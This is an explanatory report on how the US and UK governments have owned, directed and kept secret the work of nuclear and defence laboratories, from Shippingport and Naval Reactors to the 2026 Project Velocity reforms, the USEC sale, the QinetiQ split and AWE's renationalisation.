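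Shippingport began operating in 1957. In its first year it ran for more than 3,000 hours at its full output of 60,000 kilowatts, according to Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*. The Commission owned the reactor, while Duquesne Light, the local electricity company, provided the site and owned the turbine and generator. Duquesne's staff ran the station, but Rickover kept a representative in the control room who could order them to shut it down. The government therefore gave up little ownership or control at Shippingport, although it relaxed secrecy.

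#### Who released the knowledge

The Commission decided what to release, within a policy that the President and Congress set. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own licensed reactors, which they could not design without technical data. The government also wanted American manufacturers to compete with Britain and the Soviet Union, which were building power reactors too.

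From 1955 the Commission issued permits that let companies see some secret reactor data for civilian projects. It declassified much more for an international conference in Geneva that summer. For a second Geneva conference in 1958, Naval Reactors, Westinghouse and Duquesne Light prepared a book describing Shippingport in detail. Westinghouse had a strong interest in the release because it wanted to sell reactors, but it had no authority to declassify anything.

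The published work covered much of what a company needed to start designing a power station. This included the fuel Bettis developed for Shippingport, uranium oxide pellets in zirconium alloy tubes, which commercial reactors still use.

The Navy has kept secret the detailed design of its reactor fuel, the life of the core and the performance of the plant. A warship's reactor has to survive nearby explosions, change power quickly, run quietly and last for many years without refueling, and the Navy uses highly enriched uranium to meet these demands. The government could release civilian reactor designs and keep naval ones secret because the two kinds of reactor had different jobs. The separation was never complete, since both relied on the same basic physics and many of the same engineers.

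The government also shared secret propulsion technology with Britain. Under a 1958 defense agreement, it allowed Westinghouse to supply a complete submarine reactor plant for HMS *Dreadnought*. The technology stayed classified in both countries. Fluor's energy contract still has a clause on the agreement.

#### What the government could no longer control

Westinghouse became a leading seller of civilian reactors and licensed its design abroad, including to a French company. In March 1999 it sold the business, along with its government operations, for about $220 million in cash and the transfer of about $950 million in liabilities, according to CBS's *Form 10-Q* (1999). One buyer was BNFL, which the British government owned. The United States still owned Bettis, where much of the technology had begun, and Bechtel had just taken over as its operator.

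The United States could still license reactors at home and restrict exports, but it could not make the published knowledge secret again. Replacing the operator of Bettis with Bechtel in 1999 did not make the laboratory's knowledge public, because the same secrecy rules still applied.

### Federal direction compared with the weapons laboratories

Naval Reactors appears to direct its laboratories more closely than NNSA directs Los Alamos and Livermore. Its mission is narrower, and its headquarters engineers take part in design decisions that NNSA would more often leave to a laboratory. NNSA looked to industrial partners for better management, whereas Naval Reactors mostly wanted the parent company not to interfere.

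Naval Reactors' supervision differs from NNSA's in kind as much as in amount. Both require many approvals, but Naval Reactors has technical staff who understand the work and a director who stays long enough to deal with the results of earlier decisions. No public study of Bettis and Knolls is comparable to the National Research Council's study of the weapons laboratories, so engineers at Bettis and Knolls may have the same complaints as weapons laboratory staff, but outsiders haven't heard them.

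Outside scrutiny is weaker too. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no authority over the naval program, and Naval Reactors sets and enforces most of its own safety rules. Fluor has no award fee, so there is no yearly fee decision to publish, as there is for Triad. If Naval Reactors made a serious mistake in directing the laboratories, Congress and the public would have fewer ways to discover it than at Los Alamos.

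## Has anyone tried to loosen federal control?

Several official panels have asked the government to interfere less in its laboratories, and before 2025 they had little success. The boldest plan, in 1995, would have taken the laboratories out of the Department of Energy's management. The latest effort, in 2025 and 2026, left the department in charge but removed or rewrote dozens of its rules. All of these attempts were mainly about how the government directs the laboratories' operations, and none proposed to release weapons secrets.

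### Corporations instead of contractors

After the Cold War, Congress wanted to know what purpose the laboratories still served and whether they cost too much. Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary asked a task force led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, to study both questions. The task force published its report, *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*, in February 1995.

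The Galvin task force thought the contractor system had stopped working as its founders intended. The government was supposed to tell an operator what it wanted and leave the operator to do it, but Congress and the department had gradually added so many orders, audits and reviews that federal officials were close to running the laboratories themselves. The task force blamed this for high overheads and for research time lost to paperwork.

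One proposal would have turned the laboratories into nonprofit corporations under boards of trustees. The Department of Energy would have become a customer that paid for research without supervising how the staff did it. The plan targeted the department's control over how the laboratories were run, though independent corporations would eventually have raised the question of who should own the sites. Secrecy rules under the Atomic Energy Act would have stayed the same.

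O'Leary's department did not adopt the plan, and Congress never passed the law that the plan required. Congress had reason to hesitate, since it would have kept paying for laboratories it could no longer direct in detail. The task force also wanted Livermore to hand much of its weapons work to the other laboratories. President Clinton decided in September 1995 to keep all three weapons laboratories, partly because he wanted them to help maintain warheads without nuclear tests.

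A milder version of the reform survived. The department cut back its orders and set up a Laboratory Operations Board to press for better management. When Secretary Chris Wright ordered his own reforms 30 years later, he put a board of the same name in charge of carrying them out.

### A new agency, and two verdicts on federal oversight

After the Wen Ho Lee case, Warren Rudman's advisory board called the Department of Energy incapable of reforming itself and recommended a largely separate agency for nuclear weapons. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in the defense authorization law of October 1999. It wanted tighter security and a shorter chain of command, with fewer department officials giving orders to the laboratories.

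Energy Secretary Bill Richardson resisted a separate agency because he thought it would weaken his authority. Clinton signed the law creating it but told Richardson to do the new administrator's job himself. Congress objected, and a separate administrator took over in 2000.

The law transferred authority over operations from one group of federal officials to another, but didn't change ownership or secrecy. NNSA got its own chief lawyer, and its administrator can set policies for the agency unless the Secretary disapproves them, as GAO notes. Those powers later helped keep decisions at the weapons laboratories under federal control.

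By 2014 many people thought NNSA had made matters worse. Congress had appointed a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. The panel first told Congress that the NNSA experiment had failed. Its later report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, described overlapping supervision by NNSA and the rest of the department, with too much checking of individual transactions and too little attention to whether the work got done.

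Augustine and Mies wanted to put NNSA fully back under the Secretary, in a renamed Department of Energy and Nuclear Security, but Congress kept NNSA as it was. The two men also wanted to replace award fees with fixed ones, so that operators and officials would spend less time arguing over ratings. That proposal had some success, since Triad's contract has a fixed part, but more than half of the fee available to Triad in 2025 still depended on its yearly rating.

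A commission on all the department's laboratories, led by Jared Cohon and T. J. Glauthier, reached a similar diagnosis in 2015. In *Securing America's Future*, it counted more than 50 earlier studies of the laboratories over four decades, many with the same complaints. The main one of its 36 recommendations was to restore the original division of labor, in which the government decides what the laboratories should do and the operators decide how. Unlike Galvin, the commission wanted to keep the contractor system and repair it.

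The count of 50 studies reflects how hard the problem was. Panels could agree that oversight was excessive and still change little, because each rule had an office that enforced it and usually a past failure that justified it. Panel members also heard a lot from laboratory managers, who bear the burden of inspections but seldom see which accidents those inspections prevented.

### Who may approve a new building

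Wright started with construction. In a March 2025 memorandum, published in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* (2025), he ordered the change in project approvals described earlier. He also wanted to remove pay and benefits rules that no law or regulation required, and to simplify the approach to worker safety on subcontracted building sites. He asked for a study of dropping labor agreements from construction contracts. The study was to consider the risk of strikes and local opposition.

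Officials make a series of formal decisions on a large project. They agree that the laboratory needs something, then choose a design, set the cost and schedule, allow construction to start and accept the finished building. Under the old rules, more expensive projects needed approval from more senior officials, up to the Deputy Secretary for projects of $750 million or more. Wright's memorandum raised the limit for delegated approval to $300 million and reduced independent reviews for projects between $300 million and $1 billion.

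GAO found that this could affect a large share of the work. In January 2026 the department was managing 80 projects at the laboratories and weapons plants, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. Of these, 41 were expected to cost $300 million or less and could lose most of their compulsory reviews, although the law would still require cost estimates for those above $100 million. Another 25 fell into the band with fewer reviews.

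The Office of Science, which oversees ten mainly civilian laboratories, used the new freedom most, leaving many decisions to laboratory directors. It kept eight eligible projects under federal approval because of staff shortages, poor performance, nuclear hazards or similar concerns. It can also take back the power to approve a project if the project goes badly. This was a smaller change than it looks, because the office had been largely exempt from the construction order since 2011 and had followed the order's principles by choice.

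NNSA was more cautious and refused to let any operator approve a project, though it applied Wright's memorandum to its weapons plants as well as its three laboratories. Its lawyers had advised that these decisions were inherently governmental, meaning only federal officials may make them. Federal officials therefore kept the authority to approve all 13 of its projects under $300 million. NNSA did get permission in September 2025 to merge some decisions and skip early reviews that the law does not require.

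The Office of Science and NNSA interpret the same memorandum differently. If NNSA's lawyers are right about which decisions are inherently governmental, it is hard to see why a civilian laboratory's director may make them.

GAO's evidence gives some support to both sides. Supporters of the change argue that laboratory directors already check the documents that federal officials later approve. But GAO found in 2008 that frequent outside reviews had helped the Office of Science catch problems early, and it took the office off its list of high-risk programs the next year. NNSA's own analysis found that poor oversight of the contractor at its new uranium plant in Tennessee had contributed to the late discovery of large cost increases. A well-run office may need fewer reviews, but outside reviews helped the Office of Science reach that point.

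Neither the Office of Science nor NNSA had set a target for the money or time it expected to save. The department has agreed to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones by September 2027. It has assigned the Office of Science, which made most of the delegations, to compile the findings.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy's revision of its construction order was on hold. The department approved a new version on 5 August, 20 days after GAO published its report. The new order, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), covers NNSA as well as the civilian offices.

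### The directives of August 2026

The construction order was part of a much larger revision called Project Velocity, which the department began with a memorandum in October 2025. Officials were reviewing about 80 orders, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). Mark Davis, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told the local county council that the aim was to deliver the laboratory's work faster and at a reasonable cost.

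The Department of Energy announced the first results on 13 August 2026. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), it promised to keep strong oversight and said it was following three decades of advice from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. That account of GAO's advice is selective, because GAO has long complained that oversight is too weak.

Berkeley Lab, a civilian laboratory run by the University of California, reported that the department had revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of them in the lab's own contract. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two members of Congress counted 46 revisions and four cancellations, eight fewer in total. The difference may come from the security rules, where one new order replaced eight old ones.

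Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, publishes a list that shows how this worked in one contract. On 18 August, five days after the announcement, the contract gained 26 new or revised orders and lost eight. The new versions covered emergency planning, quality assurance, nuclear safety, official travel and scientific integrity, among other subjects.

Four of the eight orders that disappeared concerned security, and the new security order replaced them. The other four seem to be the outright cancellations that the letter counted. An older list of contract directives from the Department of Energy (2020) gives the titles of three: environment, safety and health reporting; the reporting of accidents and other occurrences; and the technical standards program. The fourth gave employees a formal way to pursue technical disagreements about safety.

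Losing the reporting orders could matter more than many of the revisions. Operators can still keep good accident records, but if laboratories stop reporting in the same form, federal officials will find it harder to notice when several sites share a problem.

In March 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a group of outside safety experts, wrote to Wright that it could not tell which safety standards it would need to review that year, because the department had apparently changed how it handled revisions. The board asked for a briefing and urged the department to keep consulting experts before changing the rules.

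### What happened to the security rules

The most important change for a secret laboratory is the Department of Energy's new security order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026). It canceled eight earlier orders, including Order 471.6 on information security. The Deputy Secretary's signature was enough to cancel Order 471.6 for all the department's laboratories.

The old system applied the same detailed instructions to every site. Under the new one, each operator writes a security plan based on the risks at its own site, and a federal official approves it. The plan covers measures such as locks, vaults, barriers and searches at the gates. Once approved, it has the same force as a department order, so an operator that ignores it can face civil penalties.

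| Question | Who decides under the 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Is this nuclear information secret? | Congress and the department, as before |
| Who may see it? | The department grants clearances, as before |
| May the site accept a security risk? | A federal official |
| How should the site build vaults and control keys? | The operator proposes and a federal official approves |
| How often must staff count the plutonium? | A federal official approves the schedule |
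| How should the site grade security incidents? | The site's security authority, who may work for the operator, within a federally approved plan |

No classification rule appears to have weakened. The security order still refers to the Atomic Energy Act, the presidential order on classified information and the Department of Energy's existing *Identifying Classified Information* for deciding what is classified. Government-wide regulations still cover how staff mark, store and destroy classified documents, so laboratories could not invent their own methods after order 471.6 ended.

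The rules for protecting secrets did become looser, in that the department prescribes less and leaves more to each site. Whether the secrets are less safe depends on each site's plan. A good plan could protect a particular vault better than a rule written for every laboratory. But the federal official who approves the plan has to judge an argument written by the operator's own experts, which is the weakness the Bell Report identified in 1962. An official with little technical knowledge could at least insist on a fixed rule.

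The changes apply to the weapons laboratories too, because the order covers NNSA and requires its administrator to ensure that contractors comply. NNSA sites must still plan against a standard description of possible attackers, while civilian sites work out their own. At any laboratory, the old requirements bind the operator until a contracting officer changes the contract. The director of Naval Reactors may apply the order to Bettis and Knolls as he thinks fit, in keeping with that program's separate status.

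NNSA also reissued some of its strictest secrecy rules on the same day. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) limits access to information about the features that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, and its *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) restricts information that could help terrorists build a crude nuclear device. Both kinds still have their own access categories on top of the ordinary clearance.

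Federal direction grew in one area, intelligence and counterintelligence, while the Department of Energy was loosening its rules on buildings and vaults. In February the department approved an order that reorganized this work across the laboratories (Department of Energy, 2026). According to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026), the order replaced a narrower version from 1992 and added mandatory counterintelligence requirements for contractors.

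A separate proposal could go further by making many of the department's regulations expire automatically unless officials review and renew them by a deadline. These would include regulations on classified information and whistleblower protection, according to *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons work at Livermore. If the rules on classified information lapsed, laboratories would lose guidance on how to apply the law, but weapons data would still be secret under the Atomic Energy Act. Congress has shown no wish to relax that secrecy, and under the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), the department must check documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them.

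### Does control only grow?

One explanation for this history is that accidents and scandals produce new federal rules, and nobody later wants to take responsibility for removing them. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, Los Alamos director Thomas Mason and Livermore director Kimberly Budil made a similar argument at a conference in January 2026. They said that rules written after particular incidents are hard to remove even when they have become a burden, and that earlier reforms had dealt only with the easy cases.

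The record from 1989 to 2015 mostly fits. Watkins sent in his inspectors, Galvin's plan failed, Congress created NNSA after the Lee case, and two later panels found that supervision was still too heavy.

But federal control has also loosened several times. In the decades after the war, the government directed the weapons laboratories quite loosely. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary cut Energy Department orders in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration relaxed the rules for foreign visitors before Bill Richardson, a later secretary, tightened them again. The changes of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the idea that control only tightens, because the department canceled some orders completely and rewrote dozens more within a few months.

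The better explanation is that the government directs operations more closely at some times than at others, while its ownership and the secrecy rules stay in place. Only Congress can change the secrecy law. Ownership is also more stable than direction because the government can't give up a laboratory without finding someone willing to take over a plutonium building and its liabilities, although it has sold or converted other nuclear enterprises.

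Federal control seems easier to tighten than to loosen. A single missing hard drive can bring new rules within weeks, but it took three decades of reports to produce Project Velocity. The latest relaxation is less than four months old, and a serious accident or leak could reverse it.

It also matters who receives the power that headquarters gives up. The Office of Science lets a laboratory director approve a building, which passes a federal decision to the operator's employee. Under the security order, a local federal official can approve a plan, so the decision stays with the government but moves closer to the laboratory. The department tried this second approach on a smaller scale first. In August 2025, the Office of Nuclear Energy, which oversees the Idaho laboratory, issued a similar security order that also allowed only federal officials to accept security risks (Department of Energy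 (2025)).

Most of the change at the weapons laboratories so far has been of this second kind. Their federal overseers have more discretion and fewer fixed rules, but NNSA has not given operators the final decision on construction or security risks.

### Who gains from control, and who from reform

Congress has good reasons to keep the laboratories under close direction. Its committees control the laboratories' budgets and can summon officials when something goes wrong, and Galvin's plan would have taken away some of that influence. Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray are the senior Democrats on the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the department. In a November 2026 letter on Project Velocity, they asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes weakened safety and federal oversight.

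Department officials gain authority and jobs from the rules they enforce. They also risk blame if they remove a rule and an accident follows, because investigators will know whose decision it was. If they keep a rule that saves nobody and wastes a thousand hours a year, they will probably never hear about it.

Host states gain from large, stable laboratories whether or not the rules are strict, so New Mexico and California have had strong reasons to resist plans that would shrink or close a site. New Mexico also collects tax from the operator of Los Alamos. People who live nearby have more to fear from accidents. Tri-Valley CAREs points out that more than 3,100 former Livermore employees have filed claims for illnesses they believe radiation or toxic chemicals caused. Those claims don't prove that weak rules were to blame, but they help explain why neighbors see orders as protection even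 when managers find them tiresome.

The government pays the operators' costs, owns the expensive equipment and covers most of the risk of a nuclear accident, so operators are better off than their complaints about red tape suggest. The independent corporation in Galvin's plan might have lost some of that protection or replaced the operator altogether. Operators therefore do best if they keep government ownership and money but follow fewer government rules, which is much closer to Project Velocity than to Galvin's plan.

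Scientists and engineers would also benefit from spending less time collecting approvals, and taxpayers from projects finishing sooner. Mason and Budil want oversight that depends on risk, with ordinary commercial standards where hazards are low. That seems sensible for an office block, but it is harder to apply to work where accidents are rare and severe, because a long period without an accident can mean either that the risk is low or that the old rules were working.

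The department openly worked with laboratory leaders on the changes, which is natural, since they know which rules cause trouble. Kaptur and Murray asked whether operators' staff had also drafted any of the new wording. If they did, the operators helped write the rules the government uses to supervise them.

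## Where has state ownership or secrecy ended?

Secrecy largely ended at the Argonne, Berkeley and Brookhaven laboratories, which the United States still owns and hires contractors to run. State ownership ended, at least in part, for the American uranium enrichment business and for most of Britain's defense research agency, though both continued to work under secrecy rules. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, by contrast, moved from private contractors to a government-owned company.

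Los Alamos has both a GOCO contract and a nuclear weapons mission, so its history alone cannot show which one keeps it secret. Comparing it with these other cases suggests the mission matters much more.

### The civilian laboratories

Argonne and Berkeley worked on the atomic bomb. Argonne, near Chicago, grew out of the University of Chicago's wartime reactor research, and Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory developed a way to separate uranium. Brookhaven came after the war. Columbia, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities wanted a large atomic laboratory in the Northeast, and Davis writes that Brookhaven was running within a year of their first meeting. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who helped found it, called it a "national" laboratory because he thought the word would attract scientists.

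These laboratories opened gradually in the late 1940s and the 1950s rather than through a single decision, mainly because the Atomic Energy Commission was paying for more civilian work. Davis, who directed the Commission's reactor development from 1955 to 1958, recalls that presidents and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported this expansion. The Commission set up a branch for civilian power reactors, and its research and medical divisions gave much more money to non-military science.

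Argonne and Berkeley became more open partly because other laboratories took over their most sensitive projects. Argonne did much of the early research on submarine reactors, but Rickover transferred most of it to Bettis and Knolls. Berkeley lost its weapons branch when the Regents made Livermore independent.

The Atomic Energy Act still applied, but it covered much less of the remaining work. The Act's category of Restricted Data does not include the behavior of a new particle, so when Berkeley physicists discovered the antiproton in 1955, they could publish the result without asking anyone to declassify it. By contrast, the government had to declassify reactor data before researchers could publish it, as it did with much of the technology behind civilian nuclear power.

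The contracts did not loosen in the same way. The Department of Energy's July 2026 table lists the same kind of contract for Argonne, Berkeley and Brookhaven as for Los Alamos and Livermore. Universities run Argonne and Berkeley, and Battelle runs Brookhaven with a foundation linked to New York's state university. Federal directives bind all three operators, and Watkins sent his inspectors to Berkeley even though most of its work was open.

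Berkeley and Livermore began as two sites of one laboratory, and the University of California ran both for the same federal owner until 2007. Secrecy ended at Berkeley but continued at Livermore. The difference in their work can explain this, since both had the same operator, owner and type of contract.

The same thing happens inside a single laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore have long done research on fusion and particle accelerators, much of it open, alongside their secret weapons work. The civilian laboratories also do some sensitive work. Brookhaven, for example, has supported the Department of Defense's radiological response teams.

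### Selling the uranium business

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations, or to more than 90 percent for weapons. Enrichment technology is therefore sensitive even when the customer is an electricity company.

The government built enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio, in the early 1950s. By the 1990s they mainly made fuel for power stations. Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992 to run this business at a profit. The government wholly owned the company at first.

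The government sold USEC on the stock market on 28 July 1998. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) puts the proceeds at nearly $1.9 billion. Investors paid almost $1.4 billion, and USEC borrowed the other $500 million and paid it to the government. The government also kept about $1.2 billion in cash from the company's accounts.

#### What the government kept

The investors bought the business but not the plants, which the Department of Energy continued to lease to the private company. Under the U.S. Code, the company received that lease, along with the inventories and the contracts.

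The government also kept its secrecy rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, had taken over supervision of safety and security at the gaseous diffusion plants in March 1997. It certified the plants each time it was satisfied with them, instead of issuing an ordinary license. *Report to Congress on the Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (Travers, November 1998) lists the protection of classified information among the NRC's main areas of oversight. The NRC stationed two inspectors permanently at each plant.

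Before approving the sale, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked that the new company would meet the limits on foreign ownership and the security rules for private firms with access to classified information. The Department of Energy stayed in charge of the areas that held highly enriched uranium. A presidential order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, assigned a committee of officials to monitor foreign influence over the company.

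The government gave up the power to decide how much the plants would produce and how long they would run. Unlike Triad, which could not close the plutonium building at Los Alamos for losing money, USEC could stop enriching uranium at Portsmouth for that reason, and it soon did.

#### How the company fared

USEC started with generous government help. It paid nominal rent and bought cheap electricity through the Department of Energy, and power made up nearly 60 percent of its production costs. The government remained responsible for almost all the cleanup costs from earlier years. It had also given USEC about 73 million pounds of uranium and the commercial rights to a new laser process, on which the department had spent more than $1.7 billion.

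Even so, USEC's shares lost over 60 percent of their value between the sale and October 2000. The company had suspended work on the laser process in June 1999, which left it with machinery based on nearly 50-year-old technology and much higher costs than its competitors. A year later it announced that Portsmouth would stop enriching uranium in June 2001. The department then planned to spend $630 million, about a third of what the sale had raised, partly to keep the plant on standby for five years.

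USEC also had a national security job that did not fit well with making a profit. Russia had agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of uranium from dismantled weapons and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel, and USEC was the American buyer. Because falling prices had reduced its profit, the company considered resigning in 1999 unless the government paid it $200 million. The government did not pay, and USEC kept the role.

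According to GAO, federal officials were satisfied with how USEC carried out the Russian agreement, and by October 2000 Russia had diluted about 103 tons. But USEC openly put its shareholders first, and the government was badly prepared for a disagreement. The committee overseeing the agreement kept no minutes and had no plan for replacing the company. The Department of Energy couldn't properly check the $200 million claim because it relied on USEC for the figures.

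In 2000, members of the U.S. Congress introduced a bill to return USEC to federal ownership, but it never became law. USEC kept Paducah running until May 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah deactivation begins*. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy, as Fox Business' *Power plant supplier USEC emerges from bankruptcy* reported. The Department of Energy took over management of the company's unfinished enrichment project in Ohio, according to Kossov (2014), in *DOE To Take Over Bankrupt Co.'s Uranium Enrichment Plant*. The NRC dates the return of the Paducah plant, which the government had always owned, to 21 October 2014, after production had stopped.

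#### The cost to the weapons program

Paducah was the last American plant that could enrich uranium for military use. The United States generally cannot use foreign uranium or foreign enrichment technology for this purpose, because the supplying countries allow only peaceful uses. NNSA has enough enriched uranium to last until the 2040s, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026). NNSA estimates that its three projects to secure a longer-term supply will cost about $140 billion through 2105.

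The main causes of this problem were probably old and expensive plants, too much enrichment capacity worldwide, and cheap Russian fuel arriving under an agreement the government had signed, rather than the sale. A federal agency would have faced the same costs, but it could have decided that a military supply was worth a yearly loss, whereas USEC's managers had to answer to shareholders.

The government is now paying private companies to rebuild the enrichment capacity it lost. In September 2025, without inviting other bids, NNSA gave a subsidiary of BWXT, the naval fuel manufacturer, a contract worth up to $1.5 billion to build and run a pilot enrichment plant for defense needs (NNSA 2025). The American Nuclear Society's *BWXT's Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge* reports that the plant will later make highly enriched uranium for naval reactors, and that NNSA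 will not use the technology for the commercial market.

Centrus has recovered too, with federal help. In June 2026 the Department of Energy chose it for a $900 million order to expand enrichment in Ohio, mostly for civilian reactors. World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026) reports that the first new capacity should start in 2029. Centrus's net profit was $31.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.9 million a year earlier, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

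### How Britain split its research agency

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) advised Britain's Ministry of Defence on weapons and equipment, ran its test ranges and did much of its research. The state owned DERA's sites and employed its staff, so it was never a GOCO laboratory, but it shows how a government chose which secret work to sell.

Money was the main reason for the sale. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and DERA's managers thought the agency could keep its expertise only by finding more customers and investors outside defense. They estimated in 1997 that selling the whole agency would raise £780 million. These figures come from *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor.

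The ministry first favored a plan to privatize nearly all of DERA. It dropped the plan in May 1999, mainly because the US Department of Defense was worried about the parts that worked with foreign laboratories. Under the plan it finally chose, about a quarter of the staff, including those with the most sensitive work, stayed with the state in the new Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL). The rest went to a company, QinetiQ, in July 2001.

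Officials also had to divide the files between QinetiQ and DSTL. They checked about 148,000 records of research and inventions and sent most of the material from international projects to DSTL. QinetiQ could keep other defense companies' information only if current ministry work required it. Where the two organizations shared a site, the ministry gave them separate facilities and computer systems.

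Britain's official secrets law applies to government contractors as well as civil servants, so QinetiQ was not free to publish everything it inherited. The ministry also kept a special share in the company, which let it protect important assets, such as test facilities, and veto any contract or activity that would give someone unacceptable influence against Britain's defense interests. The government promised Parliament that QinetiQ would remain a British company (Hansard, 2002).

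Another worry was that QinetiQ might advise the ministry on a purchase while bidding for the same contract. It therefore had to report conflicts of interest and keep its advising and bidding teams apart, with separate files and computers. If that was not enough, the ministry could make it withdraw its bid.

The ministry sold 37.5 percent of QinetiQ in 2003, mostly to the Carlyle Group, an American investment firm. It floated the company on the stock market in 2006 and sold its remaining stake in 2008. By November 2007, the sales had raised £576 million after costs. The ten most senior managers had invested about £540,000 of their own money, and their shares were worth £107 million when the company floated. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report* cites the auditors' estimate that taxpayers could have received £90 million more.

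Parliament's defense committee had thought the risks of selling outweighed the benefits. In 2007 the National Audit Office found that the protections seemed to be working, but warned that they would become harder to maintain as QinetiQ took on more customers. The office was reporting less than two years after the flotation, so its findings are little evidence of how well the protections lasted.

The ministry decided which parts of DERA to sell based on how sensitive each part was, so if anything, the secrecy of the work determined who would own it, rather than the reverse.

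### The return of the Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain designs, builds and maintains its nuclear warheads at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), mainly at two sites in Berkshire, Aldermaston and Burghfield. The state ran AWE directly until 1993, when the Conservative government, which was bringing private managers into many public services, hired a contractor to run it.

The first contractor was a group called Hunting-BRAE. In 1999 the government gave a 25-year contract to another group, AWE Management Ltd, according to Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* (2020). By 2020 the American defense company Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of AWE Management, and Jacobs and Serco owned 24.5 percent each.

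The arrangement was similar to the American one. The Ministry of Defence owned the sites, while the company AWE plc employed the staff and ran the work. AWE plc belonged to whichever group held the contract, so the government could change the people in charge without moving the staff to a new employer.

#### Why the ministry took it back

The government announced in November 2020 that it would end the contract early. Its official reasons were fairly general: it wanted to invest in technology, improve its relationship with AWE and manage the warhead program better.

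*No Go for GOCO*, by two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense research institute in London, gave a more detailed account. It pointed to three major building projects that were late and over budget: one for assembling and dismantling warheads, one for handling enriched uranium, and one for non-nuclear experiments on weapon designs. AWE plc had also paid a £1 million fine in 2018 after an electrical safety failure, and regulators were preparing to prosecute it over another.

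The ministry had already tried to fix the contract in 2016, when it renegotiated the terms to reward good performance and penalize delays more effectively. In 2020, the National Audit Office found that the new terms still didn't suit long, complicated building projects. Britain was also about to start work on a replacement warhead, so the ministry had a strong reason to act before the main work began.

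The ministry was partly at fault. The auditors criticized how it had set the projects' requirements, and it had lost so much nuclear expertise that it borrowed AWE staff to fill specialist jobs. The RUSI analysts therefore doubted that public ownership alone would improve the results. The Bell Report described the same lack of expertise in 1962. Buying out the contractor does not give officials the knowledge to judge its work.

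#### What changed in 2021

Wallace (2021) told Parliament in *Atomic Weapons Establishment* that the Ministry of Defence took ownership of AWE plc on 1 July 2021. *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* describes the company as a public body at arm's length from the ministry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, says AWE still employs the workforce, holds the site licenses and works under a contract with the ministry. The main difference is that the ministry now owns the operator as well as the sites.

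State control therefore grew, and Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco lost a contract that had about four years left. The government also took on more of the risk. In 2022 the ministry guaranteed AWE's main pension scheme, according to UK Parliament's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Pension Scheme* (2022).

The warhead designs stayed secret under all these arrangements, but the public may now learn a little more about the organization. As a public body, AWE has to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which did not cover it under private ownership. It also has less reason to withhold financial details as commercial secrets. More state ownership can therefore slightly reduce secrecy about money and management without changing secrecy about weapons.

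AWE shows that a government can remove the private operator altogether, whereas Los Alamos and Livermore passed from one contractor to another. The American government could also remove its contractors, since Congress has allowed it to run laboratories directly since 1946.

### Contract or mission?

The table sets these cases beside the American weapons laboratories.

| Case | Ownership and operation | Secrecy | Mission | Main customer |
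|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore | State owns, contractors run | Weapons work secret | Nuclear weapons | US government |
| Argonne, Berkeley and Brookhaven | State owns, contractors run | Mostly open | Civilian science and energy | US government |
| US enrichment plants, 1998–2013 | State owned, private company leased and ran | Sensitive technology secret | Reactor fuel | Electricity companies |
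| QinetiQ | Private shareholders own the company | Classified defense work secret | Defense research and testing | Ministry of Defence and private buyers |
| DSTL | State owns and runs | Sensitive work secret | The most sensitive defense research | Ministry of Defence |
| AWE, 1993–2021 | State owned, contractors ran | Warhead work secret | Nuclear weapons | Ministry of Defence |
| AWE since 2021 | State owns the sites and the operator | Warhead work secret | Nuclear weapons | Ministry of Defence |

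The best predictor of whether a laboratory's work stays secret is its subject. Laboratories with nearly identical contracts differ greatly in how open they are, and sensitive work stayed secret under private companies, contractors and direct state ownership. The government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement by itself seems to have little effect on secrecy.

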